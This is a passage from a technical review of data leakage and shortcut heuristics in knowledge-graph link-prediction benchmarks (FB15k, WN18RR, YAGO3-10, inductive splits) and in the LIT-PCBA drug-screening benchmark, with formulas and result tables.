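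For example, one FB15k relation gives a football player's usual position, and a joined relation gives the player's position on a particular team. Most players keep the same position throughout their careers, so the two relations contain mostly the same entity pairs. Akrami and colleagues define duplicates by this overlap. If T₁ and T₂ are the sets of entity pairs in two relations, the relations are duplicates if

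|T₁ ∩ T₂| / |T₁| > 0.8 and |T₁ ∩ T₂| / |T₂| > 0.8.

For the football relations, the two fractions are 0.87 and 0.97. Swapping the head and tail in one of the sets lets the same formula find reverse duplicates. FB15k has 84 duplicate pairs and 67 reverse-duplicate pairs, and nearly all include at least one joined relation.

YAGO3-10, a larger benchmark with over a million triples, shows how an audit can miss duplicates. Dettmers and colleagues' inverse model got only about 1% of its queries right, and they recommended the dataset for future research. But the inverse model checked only for reversed relations. Akrami and colleagues found that two relations that run in the same direction, "is affiliated to" and "plays for", make up more than 63% of the test set. The overlaps for this pair are 0.75 and 0.87, and 2,561 of the 5,000 test triples have a duplicate in the training set. A simple rule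 based on overlap reached a Hits@1 of 51.6%, compared with 46.2% for the best embedding model. The inverse model would probably have missed this pair even if it had checked both directions, because its threshold for a test set this small is about 0.98.

A third kind of redundancy is the Cartesian product relation, in which all or nearly all possible pairs of head and tail are true. FB15k has a "climate" relation that connects travel destinations to months. In Freebase, the extra node between Tokyo and January also held the average temperature, which would be worth predicting. The joined relation in FB15k records only that Tokyo has a climate in January, which is true of every city and every month.

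To find such relations, Akrami and colleagues divide the number of triples in a relation by the number of possible pairings of its heads and tails, and flag the relation if the ratio exceeds 0.8. They flagged 142 of FB15k's 1,345 relations, but those 142 hold only 13,038 triples, about 2% of the total. For nine of them, they tried the rule that every missing pairing is true. Its average Hits@10 was 98.3%, compared with 96.3% for TransE.

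Filtered ranking makes these queries even easier. Suppose the graph contains all twelve months for Tokyo and one of them is the test answer. The filter deletes the other eleven from the candidate list because they are also correct, so the only month left is the right answer. A system that only ranks months above other candidates will always rank it first.

Dividing the relations in FB15k's test set by type shows how little of the benchmark was free of these problems:

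| Type of relation | Number in the test set | ConvE's MRR |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 798 | 0.720 |
| Duplicate or reverse duplicate | 118 | 0.948 |
| Cartesian product | 78 | 0.881 |
| All others | 106 | 0.444 |

### FB15k-237, WN18RR and what the repairs changed

Toutanova and Chen derived a harder dataset, FB15k-237, from FB15k. They took the 401 most frequent relations and kept only one from each redundant pair, which left 237. They also removed every validation and test triple whose two entities had a direct link of any kind in the training set. To make WN18RR, Dettmers and colleagues kept one relation from each of WN18's seven reverse pairs, which reduced the relations from 18 to 11.

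Akrami and colleagues ran the same methods on the original and repaired datasets. The table gives their Hits@1 results in per cent:

| Method | FB15k | FB15k-237 | WN18 | WN18RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 71.6 | 1.1 | 96.4 | 34.8 |
| TransE | 26.9 | 19.1 | 31.1 | 5.1 |
| ConvE | 60.7 | 23.1 | 93.9 | 39.2 |
| RotatE | 73.8 | 23.9 | 94.4 | 42.5 |
| TuckER | 72.9 | 26.2 | 94.6 | 42.8 |

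The repair also reversed the ranking of ComplEx and TransE. By Hits@10, ComplEx beat TransE on FB15k by 72.7% to 62.4%, but lost on FB15k-237 by 42.3% to 47.5%. Both ComplEx scores come from the same implementation. A different one scored 83.2% on FB15k, which would roughly double ComplEx's lead there. RotatE and TuckER, the newest models in the study, still beat TransE on FB15k-237, but by much less than on FB15k.

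On WN18RR, TransE had the higher Hits@10, at 51.0% against 47.4%, but ComplEx had a far higher MRR, at 0.398 against 0.224. TransE's formula may explain this. Some relations are symmetric, meaning they hold in both directions. For example, WordNet lists "question" and "inquire" as related forms of each other. A symmetric relation requires both head + relation ≈ tail and tail + relation ≈ head, which is possible only if the relation's vector is close to zero. The query entity is then the best match for its own query, so the right answer may rank near the top but will rarely be first.

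Symmetric relations are also the main defect of WN18RR. A symmetric relation is its own reverse, so keeping one relation from each reverse pair doesn't remove it. About a third of the test triples (1,052 of 3,134) still have their reverse in the training set, which explains the simple rule's 34.8%. On the three symmetric relations alone, the rule's Hits@1 is 97.85%. An average over the whole benchmark combines very different results. RotatE's Hits@10 is about 96% on the category of relations that includes the largest symmetric one, but on relations where many heads share one tail, it is only 43% when predicting the tail and 21% when predicting the head.

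FB15k-237 leaves out every test triple whose entities are directly linked in the training set, which also removes some legitimate inferences. Akrami and colleagues give the example of places of birth and death, which often coincide but are different facts. A system in real use could learn from such overlaps, so FB15k-237 may underestimate how well it would do. The dataset also still includes Cartesian product relations. TransE, ConvE and RotatE all have an MRR of 0.98 on one of these, the climate relation, though that relation is too small to affect the overall score much.

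For YAGO3-10, Akrami and colleagues made their own repaired version, YAGO3-10-DR. They deleted the relation "plays for", kept one triple from each symmetric pair in the training set, and removed symmetric test triples whose entities were directly linked in the training set. ConvE's MRR fell from 0.542 to 0.204. They recommend that researchers stop using FB15k and WN18 instead of treating them as easier companions to the repaired versions.

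### Overlap between pretraining graphs and test graphs

A model that trains on several graphs can encounter test facts even if each graph has a clean split. ULTRA, first released in 2023, trains on three graphs (FB15k-237, WN18RR and CoDEx-Medium) and then answers queries about other graphs without further training. Its evaluation covers 54 other datasets, but many come from the same few sources, including Freebase, WordNet and Wikidata. Some are inductive benchmarks that researchers sampled directly from FB15k-237 and WN18RR.

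Arun, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *SEMMA*, found that 30 of the 54 datasets had at least one triple in their inference graph that was also in ULTRA's pretraining data. They call this indirect leakage, because the model has seen facts that surround the query. In direct leakage, the pretraining data contain the test triple itself. Because the count includes any dataset with even one shared triple, it is an upper limit on how many results the overlap could have affected, but it gives little indication of the size of the effect.

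Arun and colleagues then repeated their evaluation on 22 graphs that they counted as free of overlap. ULTRA's average MRR was 0.347 on these graphs, compared with 0.365 on all 54. The average for their own model, SEMMA, which also uses the names of relations, fell from 0.374 to 0.353, still slightly above ULTRA's. The decline is hard to interpret because the remaining graphs may differ in difficulty from the full set. ULTRA's average fell from 0.428 to 0.347 on datasets with new entities but familiar relations, but rose from 0.344 to 0.388 on datasets where the relations were also new.

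ULTRA's design should also limit what it can memorise. It stores no vectors for particular entities or relations and works from how relations connect within each graph, so it can't look up a fact about a named person as a conventional embedding model might. It could still benefit from having adjusted to the structure of the same part of Freebase. Testing this fairly would mean training one version of the model with the shared triples and one without, then comparing them on the same test graphs.

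### Automatic checks before and after the split

Researchers who build their own graphs can now run most of Akrami and colleagues' checks automatically. *KGATE* (Loire, Brière and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that trains embedding models and checks the full graph for duplicate, reverse-duplicate and Cartesian product relations before splitting it. The default overlap threshold for duplicates is 80%, and users can set a different one for each direction.

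After the split, KGATE removes from the training set any triple that repeats a validation or test triple through a redundant relation. Building FB15k-237 removed whole relations and many test triples, but this method leaves the test set intact. For a Cartesian product relation, KGATE puts all triples with the same head (or the same tail) on the same side of the split. If Tokyo's climate triples are in the test set, the training set contains none of them. The removed training triples remain on the list of known true answers, so ranking them highly doesn't lower a model's score.

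According to Loire and colleagues, two other widely used libraries, PyTorch Geometric and PyKEEN, check only for complete duplicates, and three more have no such check. If KGATE's default requires the overlap to exceed 80% in both directions, it would miss the two relations that dominate YAGO3-10, because one of their overlaps is 75%. A lower threshold would catch them but would also flag more relations that merely tend to occur together.

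The procedure comes from *Benchmarking the impact of data leakage*, a study of three biomedical graphs by Brière, Stosskopf and colleagues (2026). In these graphs, relations such as "binds to" and "interacts with" connect many of the same proteins, so a random split can put one record of an interaction in the training set and another in the test set. The researchers also tested whether a random sample of known drug uses resembles the predictions researchers would want. They built an independent test set by taking pairs of drugs and rare diseases from Orphanet, a specialist database, and removing any of those pairs from the graphs. The models did substantially worse on this set than on randomly selected test triples. Random selection mostly picks well-studied drugs and diseases with many connections, whereas rare diseases have few. Removing redundant triples therefore doesn't by itself make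 a random test set realistic.

### Near-copies in a drug-screening benchmark

Linked examples are also common in chemistry, where laboratories test many slight variations of the same molecule. LIT-PCBA is a benchmark for virtual screening, which picks out molecules likely to act on a given protein. It covers 15 protein targets, each with active and inactive molecules in a training set and a validation set. Its builders split the molecules using a protocol intended to reduce this kind of bias, rather than at random. *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (Huang, Knight and Naprienko, 2025) still reports near-copies of training molecules in the validation set.

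They compared molecules by their fingerprints, which are lists of 4,096 yes-or-no entries that record small structural features. The Tanimoto similarity of two molecules is the number of features they share divided by the number that at least one of them has. More than 350 pairs of active molecules, with one molecule from each side of the split, had a similarity of 0.6 or higher. There were also 2,491 inactive molecules that appeared in both sets, if one ignores differences in the three-dimensional arrangement of their atoms.

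Huang and colleagues then built a lookup with no adjustable parameters. It scores each validation molecule by its highest similarity to any active molecule in the training set. The usual measure is the enrichment factor at 1%, which is the proportion of molecules in the top 1% of the ranking that are active, divided by the proportion in the whole set, so random ranking scores 1 on average. The lookup's median enrichment factor over the 15 targets was 4.15, the same as for two modern encoders that compare molecules' three-dimensional shapes and properties.

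The exact tie is weaker evidence than it seems, because the median for all three methods falls on the same target. That target is a protein complex with 24 active molecules in its validation set, and a score of 4.15 there means that each method found just one of them. The encoders had higher means, 4.66 and 5.21 against 4.35 for the lookup. Still, the lookup came close to purpose-built models without any training, which casts doubt on how much the benchmark can show about their chemical knowledge.

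The share of the lookup's score that comes from leakage is less certain. Of the roughly 350 pairs of similar active molecules, 323 belong to a single target, and the shared inactive molecules can't help a lookup that uses only active ones. Similar molecules also often behave alike, so some of the signal would hold in real use. But drug developers usually want new types of molecule, and Huang and colleagues note that real screening projects often discard candidates whose similarity to known ones is above 0.35. A benchmark that rewards finding similar molecules therefore measures something different from what its users need.

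Huang and colleagues planned to release a corrected version but decided against it. Deleting exact copies would be easy, but removing close relatives as well would mean discarding much of the data, changing how the split works and perhaps collecting new molecules. They concluded that this would amount to building a new benchmark.

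## Splitting by entity: how cutting out subgraphs made distance give the answer away

In an inductive benchmark, the training and test graphs share no entities, so training facts can't restate test facts. But builders cut both graphs from one parent dataset, which removes every link between the two parts. This tends to lengthen the paths from a query entity to wrong answers more than the paths to right ones, so a rule that prefers nearby entities starts to work.

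### Sampling two graphs from one

Most of these benchmarks follow a procedure introduced by Teru, Denis and Hamilton (2020), in *Inductive Relation Prediction by Subgraph Reasoning*. They needed it to test GraIL, a neural network that judges a possible fact from the part of the graph around its two entities. Their own description is short, but Lee, Chung and Whang (2023), in *InGram*, wrote a version out as an algorithm. The main steps are:

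1. Pick a few entities at random from the parent dataset as seeds.
2. Add the seeds' neighbours, then the neighbours of those neighbours, taking at most 50 neighbours per entity at each hop.
3. Make the training graph from these entities and the triples that connect them.
4. Delete the training entities from the parent dataset, along with every triple that involves them.
5. Pick new seeds from what remains, and repeat steps 2 and 3 to make the inference graph.
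6. Hold out some of the inference graph's triples for testing. Teru and colleagues held out a random 10%.

Meilicke, Gemulla and colleagues call this snowball sampling. The cap of 50 must apply to every entity reached along the way, so a single seed can add up to 50 + 50 × 50 = 2,550 entities. Shomer and colleagues instead apply the cap once per hop in their example, where a seed with 30 direct neighbours and 120 entities two hops away adds 30 + 50 = 80 entities. Ten seeds could then add at most 1,000, but one of Lee and colleagues' training graphs grew from ten seeds to 4,659 entities.

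Teru and colleagues made four benchmarks of different sizes, v1 to v4, from each of three parent datasets, including FB15k-237 and WN18RR. Together, the two graphs in the largest FB15k-237 version contain more than half of the parent's entities but only about 16% of its triples.

ILPC, the Inductive Link Prediction Challenge, splits entities at random instead of using seeds and neighbourhoods. In *An Open Challenge for Inductive Link Prediction on Knowledge Graphs*, Galkin, Berrendorf and Hoyt (2022) pooled all the triples in CoDEx, a selection of facts from the public database Wikidata. They assigned some entities to the inference graph and the rest to the training graph, and kept a triple only if both its entities were in the same graph. They then deleted inference triples whose relation didn't occur in the training graph, and entities in either graph that weren't connected to its main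 part.

In the larger version, ILPC-L, about 39% of the entities are in the inference graph and 61% in the training graph. A random split in these proportions should keep about 0.39² + 0.61², or 52%, of the triples. ILPC-L has about 310,000 triples, 51% as many as CoDEx-L, the only version of CoDEx with enough entities to be its source. So this method also removes about half of the links, although it spreads the losses evenly over the graph.

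### How Personalized PageRank ranks entities

The heuristic that Shomer and colleagues tested is Personalized PageRank (PPR), a variant of the score that Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. It describes a random walk that starts at the query entity. At each step, the walk either jumps back to the start, with a fixed probability, or follows a randomly chosen link. An entity's score is the long-run share of time that the walk spends there:

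pr_s = α × Σ (1 − α)^k × W^k × x_s, summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

- s is the query entity, and pr_s is the list of scores for all entities.
- α is the restart probability, meaning the chance of jumping back to s at each step.
- k is the number of steps in a walk.
- W is the random-walk matrix, which divides the probability at each entity equally among its neighbours.
- x_s is a list with a 1 for s and a 0 for every other entity, so W^k × x_s gives the probability of being at each entity after k random steps.

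With α = 0.15, the factor (1 − α)^k is 0.85² ≈ 0.72 for a two-step walk and 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44 for a five-step walk. This decline is fairly mild, and most of the bias toward nearby entities comes from branching. If every entity had ten neighbours, the probability of following one particular path would be 1 in 100 for two steps and 1 in 100,000 for five.

Take a graph with six entities and six triples:

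- works_for(anna, acme) and works_for(ben, acme)
- lives_in(anna, oslo) and lives_in(ben, oslo)
- city_of(oslo, norway) and city_of(bergen, norway)

The query is colleague(anna, ?), and the right answer is Ben. PPR treats every triple as a plain two-way link, which discards the relations. Two-step walks from Anna reach Ben through Acme with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and through Oslo, which has three neighbours, with probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. The total is 5/12. Norway is also two links from Anna, but only the route through Oslo leads there, so its probability is 1/6. Multiplying by 0.15 × 0.72 gives contributions of about 0.045 for Ben and 0.018 for Norway. Adding the walks of all other lengths gives the final scores:

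| Entity | Links from Anna | PPR |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0 | 0.294 |
| Oslo | 1 | 0.230 |
| Acme | 1 | 0.186 |
| Ben | 2 | 0.144 |
| Norway | 2 | 0.102 |
| Bergen | 3 | 0.043 |

Excluding Anna herself, Ben ranks third, behind a city and a company, neither of which can be a colleague. PPR is therefore poor at finding the single best answer, but it can put the right answer in the top ten if few other entities are nearby.

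### Results on 25 benchmarks

Shomer and colleagues computed PPR on the graph of known facts for 25 benchmarks and ranked all entities. The table gives Hits@10 in per cent for PPR and for the best supervised model they listed. The FB benchmarks come from FB15k-237, the WN benchmarks from WN18RR, and the WK benchmarks from Wikidata. In the versions with new relations, the number in the name is the percentage of inference triples whose relation did not occur in training.

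| Benchmark | Candidate entities | Best supervised model | PPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New entities** | | | |
| WN v1 | 922 | 82.6 | 77.1 |
| WN v2 | 2,757 | 79.8 | 74.4 |
| WN v3 | 5,084 | 56.8 | 45.2 |
| WN v4 | 7,084 | 74.3 | 67.3 |
| FB v1 | 1,093 | 60.7 | 41.2 |
| FB v2 | 1,660 | 70.4 | 47.6 |
| FB v3 | 2,501 | 66.7 | 43.5 |
| FB v4 | 3,051 | 66.8 | 38.4 |
| ILPC-S | 6,653 | 25.1 | 19.8 |
| ILPC-L | 29,246 | 14.6 | 22.5 |
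| **New entities and relations** | | | |
| FB-25 | 4,097 | 27.1 | 20.9 |
| FB-50 | 4,445 | 21.8 | 20.5 |
| FB-75 | 2,792 | 32.5 | 21.9 |
| FB-100 | 2,624 | 37.1 | 22.2 |
| WK-25 | 3,228 | 30.9 | 23.2 |
| WK-50 | 9,328 | 13.5 | 10.6 |
| WK-75 | 2,722 | 36.2 | 29.5 |
| WK-100 | 12,136 | 16.9 | 15.8 |
| **Transductive** | | | |
| FB15k-237 | 14,541 | 66.6 | 2.7 |
| WN18RR | 40,943 | 59.9 | 46.2 |
| CoDEx-S | 2,034 | 66.3 | 8.6 |
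| CoDEx-M | 17,050 | 49.0 | 9.0 |
| CoDEx-L | 77,951 | 47.3 | 9.0 |
| Hetionet | 45,158 | 40.3 | 2.4 |
| DBpedia100k | 99,604 | 41.8 | 30.2 |

The largest change is in the FB15k-237 family, where PPR scores 2.7% on the parent dataset but averages 42.7% on the four versions with new entities. In the WN18RR family, it rises from 46.2% on the parent dataset to an average of 66.0%. The parent score is probably high partly because WN18RR has symmetric relations, which leave many right answers directly linked to the query entity.

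PPR scores on average about 15% lower than the best supervised models on the inductive benchmarks with only new entities, and about 22% lower on those with new relations as well. Shomer and colleagues overstate this shortfall when they write that PPR does 25–29% worse. The percentages in their results tables are larger because they measure how much higher the best model's score is, as a percentage of PPR's. On FB v1, for example, the best model's score is 47% higher than PPR's, while PPR's is 32% lower than the best model's. The table percentages average 27% and 30% for the two groups of benchmarks. The paper's 25% and 29% match a third calculation, which divides the difference between the two scores by their midpoint, regardless of which is higher.

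Some of the close results are less impressive than they look, because the trained model was weak. PPR beat the trained model only on ILPC-L, where the competitor was a version of NodePiece with about 24,000 adjustable parameters that Galkin and colleagues supplied as a starting point for their challenge. It was still the best published result when *Towards Foundation Models for Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2023) introduced ULTRA, the pretrained model discussed above. Without training on ILPC-L, ULTRA has an MRR of 0.290 there, according to Meilicke and colleagues, compared with 0.070 for NodePiece. PPR's score is a Hits@10, so it isn't directly comparable with these MRRs, but ULTRA's lead over NodePiece is so large that PPR's win is weak evidence of what trained models can do.

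The near-tie on FB-50 has a similar weakness. The listed model is InGram, but Lee and colleagues, who developed it, reported that two older models did better on FB-25 and FB-50. The WN v2 result is also somewhat uncertain, because Shomer and colleagues give the best supervised score as 79.8% in one table and 83.6% in another. The smallest benchmarks have few test queries. WN v1 has 188 test triples, which make 376 queries, so sampling error alone could move PPR's 77.1% by about four points in either direction. None of this affects the large increases over the parent datasets.

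### The distance gap

To find out why PPR worked on some benchmarks and not on others, Shomer and colleagues measured shortest-path distances, meaning the smallest number of links between two entities. For every test query, they measured the distance from the query entity to the right answer and to the wrong ones, then averaged each over all queries. The distance gap is

mean distance to wrong answers − mean distance to right answers.

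A positive gap means that right answers are closer on average. The printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, so it gives negative values for these gaps, which the paper's tables and figures show as positive.

Across the 25 benchmarks, the correlation between the distance gap and PPR's Hits@10 is 0.87. This is strong, but some correlation is inevitable because PPR favours short paths by design. The benchmarks are also not independent, since nine of them are FB15k-237 or versions of it. The comparison within each family is therefore more informative about the effect of the cut:

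| Parent dataset | Inductive versions | Gap, parent | Gap, versions | PPR, parent | PPR, versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | WN v1 to v4 | 4.1 | 6.3 | 46.2% | 66.0% |
| CoDEx-M | ILPC-S and ILPC-L | 0.20 | 0.78 | 9.0% | 21.1% |
| FB15k-237 | FB-25 to FB-100 | 0.46 | 2.42 | 2.7% | 21.4% |

Both the gap and PPR's score increase in every family. But a given gap doesn't translate into a fixed score, since PPR does about equally well on the ILPC and FB versions even though the gap is three times as large in the latter. (CoDEx-M is too small to be the parent of ILPC-L, but PPR's score on CoDEx-L is also 9.0%.)

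Trained models can use distance as well. GraIL extracts the entities that lie on short paths between the two ends of a candidate triple, then labels each with its distance from both ends. When Teru and colleagues replaced these labels with a constant, GraIL's area under the precision-recall curve (maximum 100) for separating true triples from false ones fell from 91.7 to 82.1 on FB v3. The first model tested on these benchmarks therefore had the information PPR exploits in its input, and did worse without it. The drop doesn't measure how much GraIL relies on distance alone, because the labels also mark which two entities the question is about.

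### Why the cut mainly moves wrong answers away

Removing links never shortens the distance between two entities that remain. The distance stays the same if an equally short path survives, and increases otherwise. Shomer and colleagues' explanation is that right answers usually have alternative short paths and wrong answers usually don't.

The six-entity graph shows the effect on a small scale. If the cut assigns Oslo to the training graph, Norway and Bergen can no longer be reached from Anna, but Ben is still two links away because he and Anna both work for Acme. If the cut removes Acme instead, Ben is still two links away through Oslo, and Norway's distance is also unchanged.

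The proportions in ILPC-L give a rough idea of how much spare paths help. If two entities in the inference graph were two links apart in the parent, each entity that connected them there has about a 39% chance of also being in the inference graph. With one such entity, the two-link path has a 39% chance of surviving. With m of them, the chance that at least one path survives is 1 − 0.61^m, which is 77% for three and about 92% for five. This assumes that each entity is assigned independently, which is not quite true after the later clean-up of the graph.

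Snowball sampling probably adds to the effect. Any two entities in a seed's two-hop neighbourhood were at most four links apart in the graph they were sampled from. The two ends of a test triple were direct neighbours before the triple was held out, so they are usually in the same neighbourhood. Many wrong answers are in the neighbourhoods of other seeds, and the entities that connected those neighbourhoods may be missing. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because PPR's score also rose on ILPC, which has no seed neighbourhoods.

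Shomer and colleagues compared distances in 12 inductive versions of FB15k-237 and WN18RR with those in the parent datasets. The mean distance to wrong answers rose sharply, while the mean distance to right answers stayed about the same. They also found that right answers had higher PPR scores than wrong answers at the same distance from the query entity, as one would expect if more paths lead to them:

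| Distance from the query entity | WN v4 | FB v4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 link | +17% | +5% |
| 2 links | +29% | +200% |
| 3 links | +82% | +328% |
| 4 or more links | +2,837% | +44% |

This evidence supports the explanation but doesn't test it directly, because it comes from the connections that remained after the cut. A direct test would count the short paths between the same pairs of entities in the parent dataset and check whether the pairs with more paths were the ones that stayed the same distance apart after the cut.

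The original GraIL results contain an earlier sign that the inference graphs were unusually easy. Teru and colleagues also tested their model on held-out triples from the training graphs, and its Hits@10 was higher on the new graph for five of the 12 benchmarks. On WN v1, it was 82.5% on the new graph and 65.6% on the training graph. They nevertheless wrote that performance was lower on the new graphs, and took this as a sign that the inductive task was difficult. GraIL stores nothing about particular entities, so unfamiliar ones needn't make the task harder for it, but they shouldn't make it easier either. The builders cut the inference graph from what was left after removing the training graph, which could have increased the inference graph's distance gap, although the two graphs also differ in size.

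### Regenerating the benchmarks with other settings

Shomer and colleagues used FB15k-237 to test whether different numbers of seeds or a different cap would avoid the shortcut. Their default was 10 training seeds, 20 inference seeds and a cap of 50 for each graph. They changed one of these four values at a time and sampled every setting with three different seeds for the random number generator. This gave 17 settings and 51 benchmarks, but the default is counted four times, so only 14 of the settings are distinct.

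PPR's average Hits@10 ranged from 16.6% to 40.8%, and the distance gap from 1.14 to 3.89. Even the lowest values are far above the 2.7% and 0.46 of FB15k-237 itself. The table shows the default and the most informative changes:

| Setting | Training triples | Inference triples | Distance gap | PPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 91,843 | 18,370 | 1.71 | 30.9% |
| Training cap of 10 | 7,599 | 72,688 | 1.14 | 16.6% |
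| Training cap of 25 | 43,077 | 36,054 | 1.46 | 21.3% |
| Training cap of 100 | 129,782 | 15,179 | 1.72 | 23.5% |
| 20 training seeds | 149,635 | 8,258 | 2.38 | 31.7% |
| 40 training seeds | 210,109 | 973 | 3.89 | 40.8% |
| Inference cap of 10 | 91,843 | 4,304 | 2.15 | 40.0% |
| 10 inference seeds | 91,843 | 11,177 | 1.60 | 32.5% |
| 160 inference seeds | 91,843 | 55,233 | 1.93 | 25.9% |

The results for the training graph fit the proposed cause. As the graph's cap rises from 10 to 100, the procedure removes more of the parent dataset before it samples the inference graph, and the gap grows at each step. Raising the number of training seeds has the same effect. The builder therefore has to choose between a low PPR score and a large training graph. The setting with the lowest score leaves a training graph of only 7,599 triples, less than a tenth of the default's.

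The experiment changed one value at a time, so it covered only a small part of the possible settings. For example, it didn't test a low cap combined with many more training seeds, which might give a larger training graph with a moderate gap. The results show that the shortcut is hard to avoid with simple adjustments, but not that snowball sampling always produces it. Shomer and colleagues replaced the sampling method with one that partitions the graph.

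### How much of the rise is due to longer paths

The procedure changes more than distance, including how common each answer is and how many candidates there are. The number of candidates matters because inference graphs are usually much smaller than their parent graphs.

If a heuristic ranks the right answer at position r in the parent dataset, and the builder then deletes wrong answers at random until a share f remains, the new rank will be about 1 + f × (r − 1), even if nothing else changes. FB v1 has 1,093 candidates and FB15k-237 has 14,541, so f is about 7.5%, and an answer at position 121 moves up to position 10. Hits@10 on FB v1 is therefore roughly comparable to Hits@121 on FB15k-237. Hits@10 on FB v4, which has 3,051 candidates, is roughly comparable to Hits@44. The sixteenfold increase compares Hits@10 with Hits@10 without adjusting for the number of candidates, so it combines the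 effect of smaller graphs with that of longer paths.

The regenerated benchmarks suggest that the size of the inference graph also affects PPR's score. When the number of inference seeds rises from 10 to 160, the training graph stays the same and the inference graph grows from 11,177 to 55,233 triples. The distance gap increases from 1.60 to 1.93, yet PPR's score falls from 32.5% to 25.9%. If the gap alone determined the score, the score would have risen. Across all 14 settings, the score's correlation with the gap is about 0.75, and its correlation with the logarithm of the number of inference triples is about −0.87. The two factors are related, so the correlations don't show how much each contributes.

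Ranking candidates by degree, the number of links each one has, gives a rough idea of how much a smaller graph could help without any contribution from distance. Shomer and colleagues found that this ranking scored 6.0% on FB15k-237 and an average of 19.0% on FB v1 to v4. Because it ignores the query entity, it can't benefit from shorter distances to that entity, so the threefold increase must have other causes, such as fewer candidates. PPR's increase was about five times as large. Degree isn't a perfect control, because the cut also changes how links are distributed among entities.

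FB15k-237 is also an unusually favourable starting point for the comparison, because Toutanova and Chen's repair ensured that the right answer is never a direct neighbour of the query entity. PPR usually ranks direct neighbours first, and an average entity in the training set has about 37 links, so the top ten will often consist of answers that the repair ruled out. Teru and colleagues chose their test triples at random from the sampled graph, and the comparison by distance above includes right answers one link away in FB v4. Some of the rise from 2.7% to 42.7% is therefore probably due to the removal of this restriction and not to the lengthening of other paths.

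Graph density also affects PPR's score. In the seven transductive datasets, PPR generally does better when there are fewer training triples per entity. It scores 2.4% on Hetionet, a biomedical graph with about 45 triples per entity, and 46.2% on WN18RR, which has about two. In a sparse graph, fewer wrong answers are close to the query entity. FB15k-237 has about 19 triples per entity, while its inference graphs v1 to v4 have between two and four. Their sparsity is partly the same damage already described, since cutting links makes a graph sparse. But sparsity alone doesn't guarantee a high score, as PPR reaches only 10.6% on WK-50, which has about one triple per entity.

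ILPC-L is the clearest evidence that the shortcut doesn't require a small number of candidates. It has 29,246 candidates, twice as many as FB15k-237 and more than four times as many as ILPC-S, yet PPR does slightly better on it than on ILPC-S, at 22.5% against 19.8%. PPR's score also barely changes with size across the uncut CoDEx datasets. CoDEx-S, CoDEx-M and CoDEx-L range from 2,034 to 77,951 entities, and PPR scores between 8.6% and 9.0% on all three. ILPC-L has over fourteen times as many candidates as CoDEx-S, yet PPR scores more than twice as high on it.

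The size of each effect remains uncertain. To separate them, one could compute PPR on the full parent dataset, minus the held-out triples, and rank only the entities in the inference graph. The number of candidates would be the same as in the inductive benchmark, but all the original paths would be available, so any difference between this PPR score and the benchmark's would come from the links that the cut removed.

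## Splitting by entity: how the same cut made common answers more common

Splitting a graph by entity also separates questions from their possible answers. If the entity "actor" goes into the training graph, nobody in the inference graph can be listed as an actor, and every profession triple there uses one of the remaining professions. Meilicke and colleagues call the result a frequency bias. A few answers make up most of a relation's triples, so guessing the most common one works better than in the parent dataset. The bias affects relations that connect many entities to a few shared ones, such as professions, genres or countries.

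### How three professions came to dominate

Meilicke and colleagues counted the answers to queries of the form profession(q, ?) in FB15k-237 and in the inference graphs of its four inductive versions. They also tested popularity ranking on these queries, which ranks candidates by how often they occur with the query relation. It ignores the query entity, so it gives the same list of professions for everybody. The table shows the three most common professions in each graph, their shares of all profession triples, and the MRR of popularity ranking. Shares and MRR are in per cent.

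| Graph | Commonest | Second | Third | Total of the three | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | Actor, 20.7 | Screenwriter, 7.9 | Film producer, 7.8 | 36.4 | 43.2 |
| FB v1 | Singer-songwriter, 38.4 | Comedian, 35.9 | Journalist, 8.9 | 83.2 | 58.3 |
| FB v2 | Musician, 35.0 | Writer, 27.1 | Record producer, 20.3 | 82.4 | 48.2 |
| FB v3 | Actor, 66.2 | Film director, 18.1 | Comedian, 7.7 | 92.0 | 84.8 |
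| FB v4 | Film producer, 36.9 | Film director, 27.4 | Comedian, 12.6 | 76.9 | 66.9 |

Simple arithmetic reproduces most of this change. Suppose the cut removes some professions entirely and leaves the others in their old proportions. Then

new share of a profession = old share / total old share of the surviving professions.

In FB v3, the share for actors rises from 20.7% to 66.2%, which implies that the surviving professions accounted for about 31.3% of the parent's profession triples. The formula predicts 5.5/31.3, or 17.6%, for film directors and 2.5/31.3, or 8.0%, for comedians. The actual shares are 18.1% and 7.7%. The same calculation is accurate to within about two percentage points for the other three versions. The skew therefore comes almost entirely from the missing professions, and the people in these graphs are otherwise not unusual. In FB v1, the surviving professions accounted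 for only about 7% of the parent's profession triples, and many people who had a profession in FB15k-237 have none in FB v1.

FB v3 is the most extreme case. Popularity ranking gains 42 points there but only 5 on FB v2, where the three most common professions are closer in frequency. On FB v3, 66.2% of answers are at rank 1, 18.1% at rank 2, 7.7% at rank 3 and the rest lower, so without the filter the MRR would be at most about 80%. The actual MRR is 84.8%. The filter probably explains most of the difference, because many people have several professions. If the graph already records that someone is an actor, the filter deletes "actor" from the list, and "film director" moves up to first place. Chance in the choice of test triples may also play a part.

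### Four kinds of one-step rule

To find out how much such regularities are worth on whole benchmarks, Meilicke and colleagues built a baseline from four patterns of rule. X and Y stand for any entity, c and d for particular entities, and r and s for relations. The examples come from the inference graph of FB v3:

| Pattern | Example | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| P1: c is an answer for any X | Anyone's profession is actor | 66.2% |
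| P2: if X has any link of type s, c is an answer | If somebody directed a film, their profession is film director | 33.3% |
| P3: if s connects X to d, c is an answer | If somebody won a certain visual-effects award, their film role is makeup artist | 26.3% |
| P4: if s connects X and Y, so does r | If Y is a friend of X, X is a friend of Y | 66.6% |

P1 is popularity ranking. Each pattern also has variants with the head and tail positions swapped. The baseline fills in the patterns with every entity and relation in the inference graph, and gives each resulting rule a confidence:

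confidence = number of correct predictions / number of all predictions,

where a prediction is correct if the triple is in the inference graph. For example, 26.3% of the people who won the visual-effects award have makeup artist as a film role.

To answer a query, the baseline finds all the rules whose conditions hold and gives each candidate the confidence of its best rule, without adding up evidence from several rules. For someone in FB v3 who directed a film, "film director" scores 33.3% from the P2 rule, higher than its 18.1% from popularity, but "actor" still ranks first with 66.2%. If the graph already lists the person as an actor, the filter removes that answer and "film director" ranks first.

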